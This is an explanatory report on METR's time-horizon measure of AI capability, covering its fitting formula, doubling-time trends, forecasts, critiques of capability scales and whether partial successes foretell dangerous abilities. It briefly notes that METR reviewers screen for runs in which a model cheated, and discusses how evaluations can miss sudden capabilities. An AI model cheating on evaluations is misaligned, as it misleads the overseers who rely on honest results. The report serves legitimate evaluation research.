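Item response theory estimates a task's difficulty from the results of the models that attempt it. Analysts therefore cannot place a task on the scale until some model has solved it, and the units mean nothing outside the scale. METR avoids both problems by measuring a task's difficulty in human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to complete it. It measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the human time of tasks that the model completes with a stated chance of success, usually 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

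People can complete and time a task years before any model can do it, so a scale based on human working time can extend far beyond the abilities of current models. It can also extend far below them. METR's original tasks ran from one second to 30 hours on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling of human time covers the same distance. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method. The revised version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025). That is a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly 12 doublings, yet both models fit on one chart.

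### Why time should track difficulty

A task can be long without being hard, so measuring difficulty in human time needs some defence. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's summary of the research, argues that AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with single steps. A long task has more points at which an agent can fail, as in the earlier example of a task with 30 steps.

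The data support this view on average. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' success rates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that human time is a good guide to difficulty for models overall, although the relation has a notable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives clear exceptions, including simple spatial puzzles that people solve quickly and models do not, and work that takes people an extremely long time and models very little. It still describes human time as a useful "common currency" for comparing very different kinds of tasks.

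### From timed people to a fitted curve

The original collection had 170 tasks from three sources. The shortest were 66 single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 came from HCAST, METR's set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take a person from one minute to about 30 hours. A nine-minute task might be to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute task might be to write a program that converts data from one format to another. The other seven were the eight-hour research problems of RE-Bench.

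Many benchmark designers keep only the questions that current models get wrong, which guarantees low scores at the start. Kwa and colleagues avoided this. They wrote the 66 short tasks before seeing any model attempt them, and most HCAST tasks are meant to be realistic rather than as hard as possible.

METR then hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. For the first paper, METR collected over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the human time is two hours. The RE-Bench tasks have a fixed rating of eight hours, and the researchers estimated the times for 21 HCAST tasks that had no timings.

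Leaving out failed attempts probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed the most time are the most likely to give up. This could matter a good deal, since only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for the failures raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

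METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that it updates with new results, describes the next step, in which models attempt each task in six independent runs with limits on time and the amount of text. The first paper used about eight runs. METR marks each run as a success or a failure, with no partial credit. On tasks with a continuous score, a run succeeds only if the model reaches the target that the human workers were aiming for. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model cheated, and the whole process takes at least a week or two.

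Running each task more than six times would add little. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third and failed in every run on another third. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from which tasks happen to be in the collection, and only adding tasks can reduce it.

METR groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine crossword tasks therefore counts three times as much as a single unrelated task, rather than nine times.

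Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's weighted results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the AI model's chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, and α and β are the values that best fit the model's successes and failures. Since log₂(1) is 0, α is the model's log-odds of success on a one-minute task. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the log-odds by β. The formula resembles the two-parameter model of item response theory, but difficulty comes from the human time, and the slope belongs to the AI model instead of the item.

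### Reading the horizon off the curve

At a success rate of 50% the log-odds are zero, so α = β × log₂(t). Solving for t gives the 50% horizon:

h = 2^(α/β)

For a model with α = 4 and β = 0.5, this is 2⁸, or 256 minutes. For any other success rate p, the horizon is

t = 2^((α − ln(p/(1 − p))) / β)

At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, and ln 4 is 1.386. The exponent is (4 − 1.386)/0.5 = 5.23, so the 80% horizon is about 37 minutes. The same curve gives the model's chance on tasks of other lengths:

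| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 8 minutes | 92% |
| 37 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 74% |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 39% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 17% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 7% |

The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. This model would fail a quarter of tasks that take a person an hour, yet it would still complete about one week-long task in six, if the curve holds that far out. The lower rows are more relevant to anyone worried about an attacker who can try repeatedly, and the upper rows to an employer who needs dependable work.

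The 80% horizon in this example is nearly seven times shorter than the 50% horizon. For real models, Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter, which corresponds to a β between about 0.54 and 0.69. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* describes a simpler curve, on which an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of human time. On that curve, the 80% horizon would be about three times shorter than the 50% horizon. Real success rates fall more gradually, perhaps because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty.

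The example model's 99% horizon is 26 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured in human working time, though people often take it to mean that the model can work by itself for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that they complete, so a model may finish a two-hour task in well under an hour.

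A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on METR's two-hour tasks, not on all work that takes a person two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear goals that a program can check. METR found that horizons grew at similar exponential rates in other fields but differed in length, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Even within METR's own tasks, "half the time" can mean near-certain success on some and near-certain failure on others, as it did for GPT-5.

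A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. The long tasks METR has in mind are ones like debugging a complex system, where each repair uncovers a new problem that only someone who has followed the earlier ones can understand.

METR's human times also come from workers who know their field but are new to the particular project. Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own software and found that they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor two hours could therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. The models' results matched what the contractors' times would predict, and were worse than the maintainers' times would predict. So an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do what an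 employee who already knows the project does in a day.

### Seven months, then about four

The first version of the paper tested 13 models released from 2019 to early 2025. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. When Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date, the points lay close to a straight line, which means the horizon had grown exponentially, doubling about every seven months.

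They also read failed runs to see what had improved. In 12 of its 31 failures, a GPT-4 model from late 2023 kept repeating an action that did not work, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failures, compared with about a quarter for GPT-4. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks.

Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly shorter. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, but its *february 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the larger set nearly saturated. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal,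 2026) gives the new doubling time as 3.6 months and reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

| Estimate | Models released | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, revised version | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days |
| METR, original tasks | since 2023 | 165 days |
| METR, January 2026 tasks | since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
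| METR, January 2026 tasks | since 2024 | 89 days |
| METR's November 2026 update, from Faisal | recent models | about 110 days (3.6 months) |

Growth has very probably sped up since the early years, but it is much less clear whether it is still speeding up. METR's January estimate of 131 days had a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, which includes the November figure.

Part of the change also comes from the tasks. Between the second and third rows of the table, METR changed its task collection and replaced the software it used to run the models, and the doubling time fell by a fifth. The new software accounts for only a small share of the changes in the horizons. On the new tasks, the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 changed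 less, rising from 4 hours and 50 minutes to 5 hours and 20 minutes in the January revision. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's developers, quotes the earlier figure.

### Why the trend is firmer than the horizons

If METR happened to pick tasks that suit models well, every model's horizon would be too long by a similar factor. On a logarithmic chart, this moves the whole line up without changing its slope, so the doubling time can be quite accurate even when the individual horizons are not.

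In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried.

An error that varies with task length is more serious, because it changes the slope of the trend line. Kwa and colleagues found a likely case when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, which uses estimates of how long an engineer familiar with the software would need instead of measured times. The time horizon doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the estimates were too low for the easiest tasks. Weak models solve mainly those tasks, so their horizons would be too short and later growth would look too fast.

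METR's own times could have the opposite fault. If the people who attempted the longer tasks were more skilled than those who attempted the shorter ones, the recorded times for the longer tasks would be too short, and growth would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data and has asked METR for more data.

### Progress that a hard test would have missed

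The case for using this measure as a warning system depends on its short tasks. Suppose a developer in 2019 had worried about AI that could do eight hours of skilled software work, and had built a test of 50 such tasks. The last column below shows the expected scores, calculated from METR's horizons and assuming a β of 0.6 for every model.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Expected successes in 50 |
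|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | 0.01 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 29 |

GPT-4 would have had an even chance of scoring zero, like GPT-2 four years earlier. The horizon doubled almost seven times in those four years. The short tasks would have shown that progress, but the developer with the hard test would have seen no progress until perhaps a year before models passed the halfway mark.

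The trend also gives a date for any length of task. If the horizon doubles every D months, then

months to go = D × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, the horizon doubled about every 7.3 months. Eight hours was another 7.1 doublings away, so extending that trend would have given a date in the middle of 2027. Models actually reached eight hours around February 2026, almost a year and a half earlier. A forecast four years ahead that is wrong by that much is still far more useful than a row of zero scores. But because it assumed a constant pace, it would have predicted the capability too late, which is the dangerous direction for an error.

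A shorter-term forecast was also too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January prediction that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20. By early March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. If the working week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra means 40 hours, models had reached the top of Cotra's range by November. At the recent pace, horizons grow from 24 to 40 hours in only about three months. However, METR had changed its tasks again by November, and it considers any estimate above 16 hours on the January tasks unreliable.

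Kwa and colleagues chose a working month of 167 hours as their target. They reasoned that a new employee begins to be useful after about that long, and that they could not rule out catastrophic harm from a system able to do such tasks. They originally forecast that AI would reach this target between late 2028 and early 2031. Opus 4.5's estimated horizon in November 2025 was 320 minutes, which is five doublings short of a working month. AI would reach the target in October 2028 if the horizon doubles every seven months, in September 2027 at 4.3 months and in May 2027 at 3.6. For planning safeguards, the choice between these doubling times matters more than any likely error in the starting point. Even if Opus 4.5's true horizon were half the estimate, the date would be only one doubling later.

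### Horizons for hacking

A developer would ideally measure a separate horizon for each dangerous skill, because the ability to do a month of software work is not itself dangerous. Hacking is the easiest skill to start with, since competitions already record how quickly people solve each challenge. The 11-minute limit on Cybench came from such records, but it reflects only the longest challenge that any model solved, which can depend on a single lucky success. A 50% horizon is less sensitive to one success because it uses all the results.

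*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) estimates a 50% horizon, as METR defines it, from a public hacking contest. The researchers ran an AI track at Cyber Apocalypse, which the training company Hack The Box held in March 2025. Of the 8,129 human teams that registered, 3,994 solved at least one challenge. Two AI teams entered four agents. The agents left enough challenges unsolved for the researchers to fit a curve and calculate the horizon, using the times of the top 1% of human teams.

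The contest supplied thousands of human attempts without anyone having to hire experts, which removes much of the expense of METR's approach. But contest time measures working time only loosely, because a team may have several members and may spend part of the time on other challenges. Using the top 1% of teams also gives agents a shorter horizon than using average teams would, because elite teams work faster. Two hacking horizons are comparable only if the people timed were equally skilled, and neither is directly comparable with METR's figures for contractors working alone.

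### Estimating a horizon from other benchmarks

METR cannot measure every model because a full evaluation takes more than a thousand runs. In May 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon. It takes less work to infer the horizon from a capability index. Epoch AI's index correlates closely with the logarithm of the horizon, so anyone can fit a line to models that have both numbers and use it to estimate the horizon of a model that has only the index.

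Two models are enough for a rough conversion from index to horizon. GPT-4 has an index of 126.2 and a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5 has an index of 150 and a horizon of 214 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled almost six times over 23.8 points, or about once every 4 points. Claude Fable 5 has an index of 162.5, which is 12.5 points above GPT-5, so at the same rate its horizon would be about 31 hours. The uncertainty in its index alone widens this estimate to between 18 and 55 hours.

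The slope adds more uncertainty. The index has risen by 14 points a year in the period of reasoning models. If the horizon doubled every 4.3 months over the same period, each doubling corresponds to 5 points instead of 4, and Claude Fable 5's horizon would be about 20 hours. These estimates are free and good enough to show whether a new model warrants a full evaluation, but a developer should not use them to decide that a model is safely below a threshold. Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that converted horizons are dozens of times longer than those OpenAI and Google have found in their own work.

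## The view that no scale gives a dependable warning

Epoch AI's capability index and METR's time horizon convert into each other fairly well, so they must carry much the same information. Yet on a chart, the index rises in a nearly straight line, while the horizon, plotted in hours, curves upwards. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that both charts show the same progress on differently stretched axes, and that neither axis measures capability. The numbers show which of two models is better, but not by how much. If so, a developer has no sound basis for saying that progress has sped up, or that a model is halfway to a threshold.

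Other sceptics doubt that the scores are relevant to harm. Harm may require a model to succeed at every step of a task, and it may come from one skill that a general score hardly reflects.

### Order, distance and ratio

In the 1940s the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales of measurement by how freely one can change the numbers without changing their meaning. An ordinal scale records only order, so any increasing function of it, such as the logarithm, will do just as well. Stevens's table, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, gives the hardness of minerals as an example and puts raw test scores in the same class. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts everywhere, and one may only stretch and shift the numbers:

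y = ax + b, with a > 0

A ratio scale also has a true zero, which leaves only the choice of unit, such as kilograms or pounds.

Celsius is an interval scale. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and this stays true in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. But on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, 20°C is only 3.5% hotter than 10°C, not twice as hot. People who could tell which of two objects was hotter, but had no thermometer, could label three objects from coolest to hottest as 1, 2 and 3, or equally well as 1, 2 and 100. They could not say whether the second was closer in temperature to the first or to the third.

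According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), Stevens argued that researchers should use only statistics that stay the same under every legitimate choice of numbers. A rate of progress is a difference in capability divided by time, so it needs at least an interval scale, and calling one system "twice as capable" as another needs a ratio scale. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) classes leaderboards as ordinal, a hypothetical score from item response theory as interval, and training time as ratio.

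### One set of results, three rates of progress

Suppose five models appear six months apart and the time horizon doubles with each one. The last column is based on an assumed slope (β) of 0.6, as in the earlier example of a developer with a hard test.

| Model | Horizon in hours | Doublings since the first model | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 65% |
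| 3 | 4 | 2 | 77% |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 86% |
| 5 | 16 | 4 | 92% |

Progress accelerates when measured in hours, with gains of 1, 2, 4 and 8. It is steady in doublings and slows in success rates, where the gains are 15, 12, 9 and 6 points. All three columns put the models in the same order, and each can be calculated from either of the others. If the threshold is 16 hours, the fourth model has come 47% of the way from the first model to the threshold in hours, 75% in doublings and 86% in success rates.

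Real measures have the same problem. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8 every year, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds.

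Using horizons in hours as a direct measure of ability leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 about twelve, so the step between these neighbouring versions would be a greater advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with how hard it is for them. If so, the logarithm of the horizon is closer to what people mean by ability.

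The sceptics disagree about this measure. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, is fairly unconcerned about time horizons because they estimate a real quantity, and objects mainly to scores that count successes on a varied set of tasks. FrontierMath, for instance, has 300 problems in its original three tiers. A jump of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems, but the score alone doesn't show whether the jump came from a broad gain in mathematical ability or from one new skill that applies to 60 similar problems.

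### Distances that come from the formula

Item response theory estimates how far apart models are as well as their order, but the distances depend on the curve it assumes. Ho and colleagues assume that a benchmark score rises roughly linearly with capability, except near the floor and ceiling, and they smooth this into the logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, this curve makes going from 27% to 50% a gain of one unit and going from 50% to 88% a gain of two. Lewis points out that the data cannot determine which curve is right. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits about as well as the logistic curve, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864.

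The method also assumes that the benchmarks' curves differ only in position and steepness, which Lewis doubts. Without that assumption, the data determine only how the models rank, and an analyst could stretch the scale to make progress appear to speed up or slow down.

Lewis also mentions an objection from Joel Michell, a critic of psychological measurement. If every model above an item's difficulty passed it and every model below failed, the results would give only an order. A model that passed ten items would be better than one that passed nine, but nobody could say how much harder the tenth item was. It seems suspicious that information about the distances between items should be lost just when the items become perfect. Lewis does not think this settles the matter, because an item with such a sharp cut-off gives less information than one that models pass some of the time.

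These doubts apply to the acceleration of 2024, which appears in both the index and the horizon. Many benchmarks released from that year on test multi-step reasoning, which the new reasoning models are good at. Lewis found that the newer benchmarks in Epoch AI's index were on average about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. METR's collection similarly combines very short tasks with longer ones, and its trend bends near the point where the two sets meet. The two measures may therefore agree because they share a quirk in how they were built. Lewis calls this far from conclusive, since the same pattern would appear if the newer benchmarks really were steeper and the statistics had correctly allowed for it.

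One remedy is to tie a scale to familiar points, as Celsius does with the freezing and boiling points of water. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) discusses AI scales in these terms. Epoch AI's index has no such anchor for danger. In a comment on its release, luke_emberson called it "an abstract number" with no value that corresponds to human-level general AI. Even two good anchors would not settle what the values between them mean. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol one that agree at both fixed points still differ slightly in between, because the liquids expand slightly differently.

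### What a forecast needs

The lack of a natural unit harms forecasts less than one might expect. In the table, the fifth model reaches 16 hours, four doublings and 92% at the same moment, so the date of crossing does not depend on the scale. A forecaster needs a scale on which past results follow a simple pattern, and the pattern has to continue, but the forecaster need not believe that each doubling adds an equal amount of intelligence. A commenter on *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly suggests that straight lines may tend to stay straight even on an axis that someone warped to straighten them.

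Choosing the wrong scale can still lead to a bad forecast. Suppose a forecaster has seen only the first three models and extends a straight line to the threshold. In doublings, the line reaches the threshold at the fifth model, which is correct. In success rates, it does so at the fourth, about six months early, and in hours at about the eleventh, three years late. The forecaster should notice that 1, 2 and 4 hours do not lie on a line. But success rates of 50%, 65% and 77% nearly do, and on a test of 50 tasks each has a standard error of six or seven points, which is too large to reveal the slight curve.

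Some findings hold on a wide range of scales. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a price index for AI services on a capability scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary, and changing either one doesn't affect the index. Ord shows that if capability grew to infinity by some date, so would its logarithm, although a success rate would only reach 100%. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, repeats its analysis on two other capability scales. Two of its three findings held on both, and the third on only one. Repeating an analysis on other scales takes little work, and claims of acceleration ought to pass this check.

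Statisticians have also disputed Stevens's rule. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who apply it ignore the original criticisms of it and decades of progress in data analysis. Lewis accepts that averages and regressions on IQ scores give sensible answers even though the intervals are doubtful, and that another reasonable curve would leave the index's broad trend much the same. The measurement argument therefore seems strong against claims about the size of a step, but rather weak against a forecast with a good record on its own scale.

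### When only complete success counts

A second argument applies even to a scale with perfect units. An attack with many stages can fail at any of them, so what matters is how often a model completes the whole attack. A partial score that rises smoothly may be reassuring, but it doesn't measure that rate.

Suppose an attack has ten stages, which evaluators test separately and weight equally. Model X passes each of nine stages 99% of the time and always fails the other, while model Y passes every stage 90% of the time. If the stages are independent, the results are as follows.

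| Model | Partial score | Complete success |
|---|---|---|
| X | 89% | 0% |
| Y | 90% | 35% |
| X's successor, which passes all ten stages 99% of the time | 99% | 90% |

X and Y have similar partial scores, but only Y can carry out the attack. A ten-point gain in partial score then takes X's family from no successes to a 90% success rate. A developer who had watched the partial score rise gradually over several generations might have expected the rate of complete success to do the same.

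Much of the trouble comes from scoring the stages together. Separate results would show that X lacks only one skill, which is a far better warning than a row of zeros. Treating X as harmless would also be a mistake, because a person or another model could supply the missing stage. The argument is therefore more convincing for attacks that a model carries out alone than for misuse by people. Still, separate results do not show when models will gain the missing skill, and only experiments can establish how reliably partial successes come before complete ones.

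Witkin's *Against the METR graph* raises a related objection. METR acknowledges that very few of its tasks penalize a single mistake, partly because timing people on such tasks would be more expensive. An intruder in a well-defended network may not get a second chance. Even a model that could repair all its own errors would often fail there, because every action carries some risk of detection. By this reasoning, a test that tolerates mistakes overstates what a model could do in a hostile setting. That would cause alarms that come too early, a different problem from late detection.

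Witkin argues that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from METR's benchmark. A reader replies below the article that the graph "clearly contains a bunch of signal" and asks critics to write down exactly where they expect the trend to break. The reply seems right, since a list of faults does not show how large the resulting errors are or in which direction they go.

### One number and many abilities

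Even ranking models requires assuming that one is simply better than another. Lizka describes two models, apparently Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, with uneven results on FrontierMath. One solved about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest tier, while the other solved about 60% and 5%. The first scores higher overall only if the hardest tier counts for more than 57% of the total, so the ranking depends on how the benchmark's designers weight the tiers.

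Perrier warns that a single scale of capability may not exist if systems excel at some tasks and lag on others. Suppose three models rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on hacking; B, C, A on biology; and C, A, B on persuasion. Then A beats B on two of the three tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Because these comparisons form a cycle, giving each model a single score cannot reproduce them.

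The greater worry for a warning system is that an average can hide a dangerous improvement in one field. An index that averages ten fields rises by three points whether every field improves by three points or hacking improves by 30 and the others stay the same. Epoch AI acknowledges a version of this problem in a caveat quoted in *Frontier Lag*, which says that narrow models can get low scores on its index "despite being very capable within their domain".

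The obvious reply is to keep a separate scale for each dangerous skill, as some evaluators already do for hacking. This answers most of the objection, which is to using a single number. But hacking is also a bundle of skills, and someone has to decide in advance which of them to measure separately. Each narrower scale also has fewer tasks and less data behind it.

### What the sceptics would do instead

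Lizka would track milestones, asking whether a model can do a particular thing yet, instead of reducing progress to a number. To judge how much models have improved, people could compare their outputs side by side. A demanding end-to-end test, such as breaking into a realistic company network, fits this approach well because it measures complete success and needs no scale. But this kind of test also suffers most from floor effects. Evaluators can add easier milestones below it. To estimate the time remaining, however, they need to know how long models take to get from one milestone to the next, which again means extending a trend.

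Lizka also favours uplift studies, trials that compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. These have natural units, such as hours saved or critical errors avoided, and when the concern is misuse, they measure something close to the danger itself. Their main drawback is that they are slow, as Anthropic's virology trial was, and a new model may be released before the results are ready. The units are also imperfect, since halving the number of errors does not necessarily double the danger.

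Lewis would replace the general question with specific ones and look at several kinds of evidence for each. For hacking, Lewis would use evidence such as recorded incidents, insurance premiums, newly catalogued software flaws, tests and testimony from people in the field. Lewis also finds economic figures appealing because it is obvious why a doubling of unemployment would matter, but admits that they lag behind events and may be of little use for early warning. Incident data have the same weakness, since the first clear signal may be the harm itself.

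Natural units do not make extrapolation safe either. One reader of Lewis's essay calls revenue "a pretty nice number" but notes that extrapolating its trend would put Anthropic's earnings level with the rest of the world economy in about three years. Another reader runs Q16, a company that planned to start quarterly assessments in October 2026. Its panel members answer concrete questions about what changed in the quarter. Q16 combines their answers into a probability-style judgement of how close AI is to a defined threshold, and publishes how much the panel disagrees. This method avoids claiming to measure capability in units, but the reader concedes that defining the threshold raises the same difficulty.

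The remaining option is to adopt safeguards without waiting for a measurement. Ord lists possible restrictions on using AI to build better AI, including bans on certain methods, meaningful human control, pauses at set capability levels and limits on how much capability may rise per month. The first two need no scale. A pause needs only an ordering, to tell whether a model has passed the set level. A monthly limit would need the unit that Lewis says is missing. Anthropic's promise of a sabotage report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5 also needs only an ordering.

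Such rules protect against detecting a dangerous capability too late, but they also restrict the use of models that may turn out to be harmless. Filters block some legitimate biologists and security researchers along with attackers. The developer also has to decide how strong the safeguards should be, which depends on what the model can do.

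## Do partial and rare successes foretell complete ones?

Evaluators who give partial credit, or repeat a task until a model succeeds once, expect small signs of an ability to appear before the full ability. Safety frameworks depend on the same expectation. A developer who tests a model, finds nothing alarming and then trains a stronger one assumes that a dangerous ability would first appear in a weaker form.

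### The precursor assumption

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) call these weaker forms precursor capabilities. They split the expectation into the assumption that measurable precursors exist and the assumption that evaluators will detect them before the dangerous capability arrives. Google's safety buffer explicitly relies on both assumptions.

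The assumptions can fail in two ways. The dangerous capability may follow its precursor so quickly that the next scheduled test comes too late. Or a single underlying change may produce both in the same model, in which case even constant testing would give no warning.

The gap can also close without a new model. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of software flaws of one type. With better software around it, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. They add that a model with most of the skills for a task might learn the missing one during the task.

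In a task with fixed stages, partial success must come before complete success within a single run, since an agent cannot finish step 32 without having done the first 31. But early warning requires an earlier model that got partway and stopped. If one generation of models fails at step 2 and the next finishes the task, evaluators get no warning, even though every successful run passed through all the stages.

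Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot reliably forecast what future models will do. Their argument shows that precursors guarantee nothing, but not how often precursors fail to appear, and the paper has no count of abilities that arrived with and without them. How often they fail to appear matters more when the worry is a model that acts against its developer, because training the model and using it internally may already be dangerous. When the worry is misuse, a developer can still discover a sudden ability after training and withhold the model.

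### Milestone estimates against actual success rates

Højmark and colleagues tested directly whether partial results predict complete ones. They examined the two methods from Google DeepMind. One multiplies an agent's success rates at successive milestones, and the other measures how much help the agent needs from an expert. Their ten tasks came mainly from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and involved running code, using a terminal and solving logic and mathematics problems. Each subtask depended on the result of the one before, which should suit the milestone method.

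The researchers ran GPT-4o on most of the tasks and GPT-3.5 Turbo on the easier ones, with 100 attempts at each whole task and 100 at each milestone. To start an agent partway through a task, they gave it the steps up to that point from one of the models' own successful runs. This avoids doubts about whether starting points prepared by a person are realistic.

Milestones make the estimate less noisy. If an agent passes each of two milestones 10% of the time, 200 attempts at the whole task give a standard error of about 70% of the true rate. Splitting those into 100 attempts at each milestone reduces it to about 43%. The expert method also reduces noise, because the expert keeps every run on track, so no run ends as an uninformative zero.

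Højmark and colleagues compared the milestone estimates with the true success rates under two marking rules. Under the strict rule, a run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right value at every milestone, in order. The true rate lay inside the estimate's 97.5% interval on nine of the ten tasks. Under the ordinary rule, only the final answer counted. The true rate then lay inside the interval on three of the ten tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low.

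So the multiplication works, and the error comes from prescribing a route. If an agent takes the planned route in 40% of runs and another route in the other 60%, and succeeds half the time on either, its true success rate is 50%. But an evaluator who counts only the planned route will estimate 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, and more runs will only narrow the estimate around 20%. Højmark and colleagues give the example of crosswords, because people can fill in the answers in almost any order, and note that someone debugging a large program can often start in several places.

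A constant bias would not distort a trend much. But a more capable model will probably find more routes, so the underestimate may grow just as the model approaches the threshold.

The expert method did worse. Its estimates were too low on every task and had little correlation with the true rates. In statistical terms it is a form of importance sampling, in which one draws from a convenient distribution and corrects each draw x by a weight:

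w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Here p is the chance that the agent would have acted this way alone, and q is the chance that it does so when the expert chooses. At a step where almost any action helps, the correct weight is close to 1, well above the method's maximum of 1/2. The poor correlation is the more serious problem, because it weakens the hope that the amount of help could at least track progress between models.

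Both methods therefore err on the reassuring side, by underestimating what the agent can do. A developer can treat a milestone estimate as a rough lower bound on the agent's ability, provided that the prepared starting points do not make the later stages easier than they would really be. The estimate is weak evidence that an agent is still far from success.

### Jumps that remain on a finer scale

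Du, Zeng and colleagues provide the best evidence that some jumps remain under finer scoring, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and repeatedly tested them on 12 sets of questions during training. They compared the scores with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text and falls as training continues.

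On eight of the sets, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. Those four covered general-knowledge exams and school mathematics problems, each in English and Chinese. Models of different sizes followed the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time matched a larger one with the same loss. The 28 smaller models that Du and colleagues also trained, on less text, stayed close to chance on those four sets.

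This looks much like the second failure that Barnett and Thiergart describe. Exams and mathematics problems are quite different tests, but the models began to improve on both at about the same loss. An evaluator who had used the exams as a precursor for the mathematics problems would have had almost no lead time.

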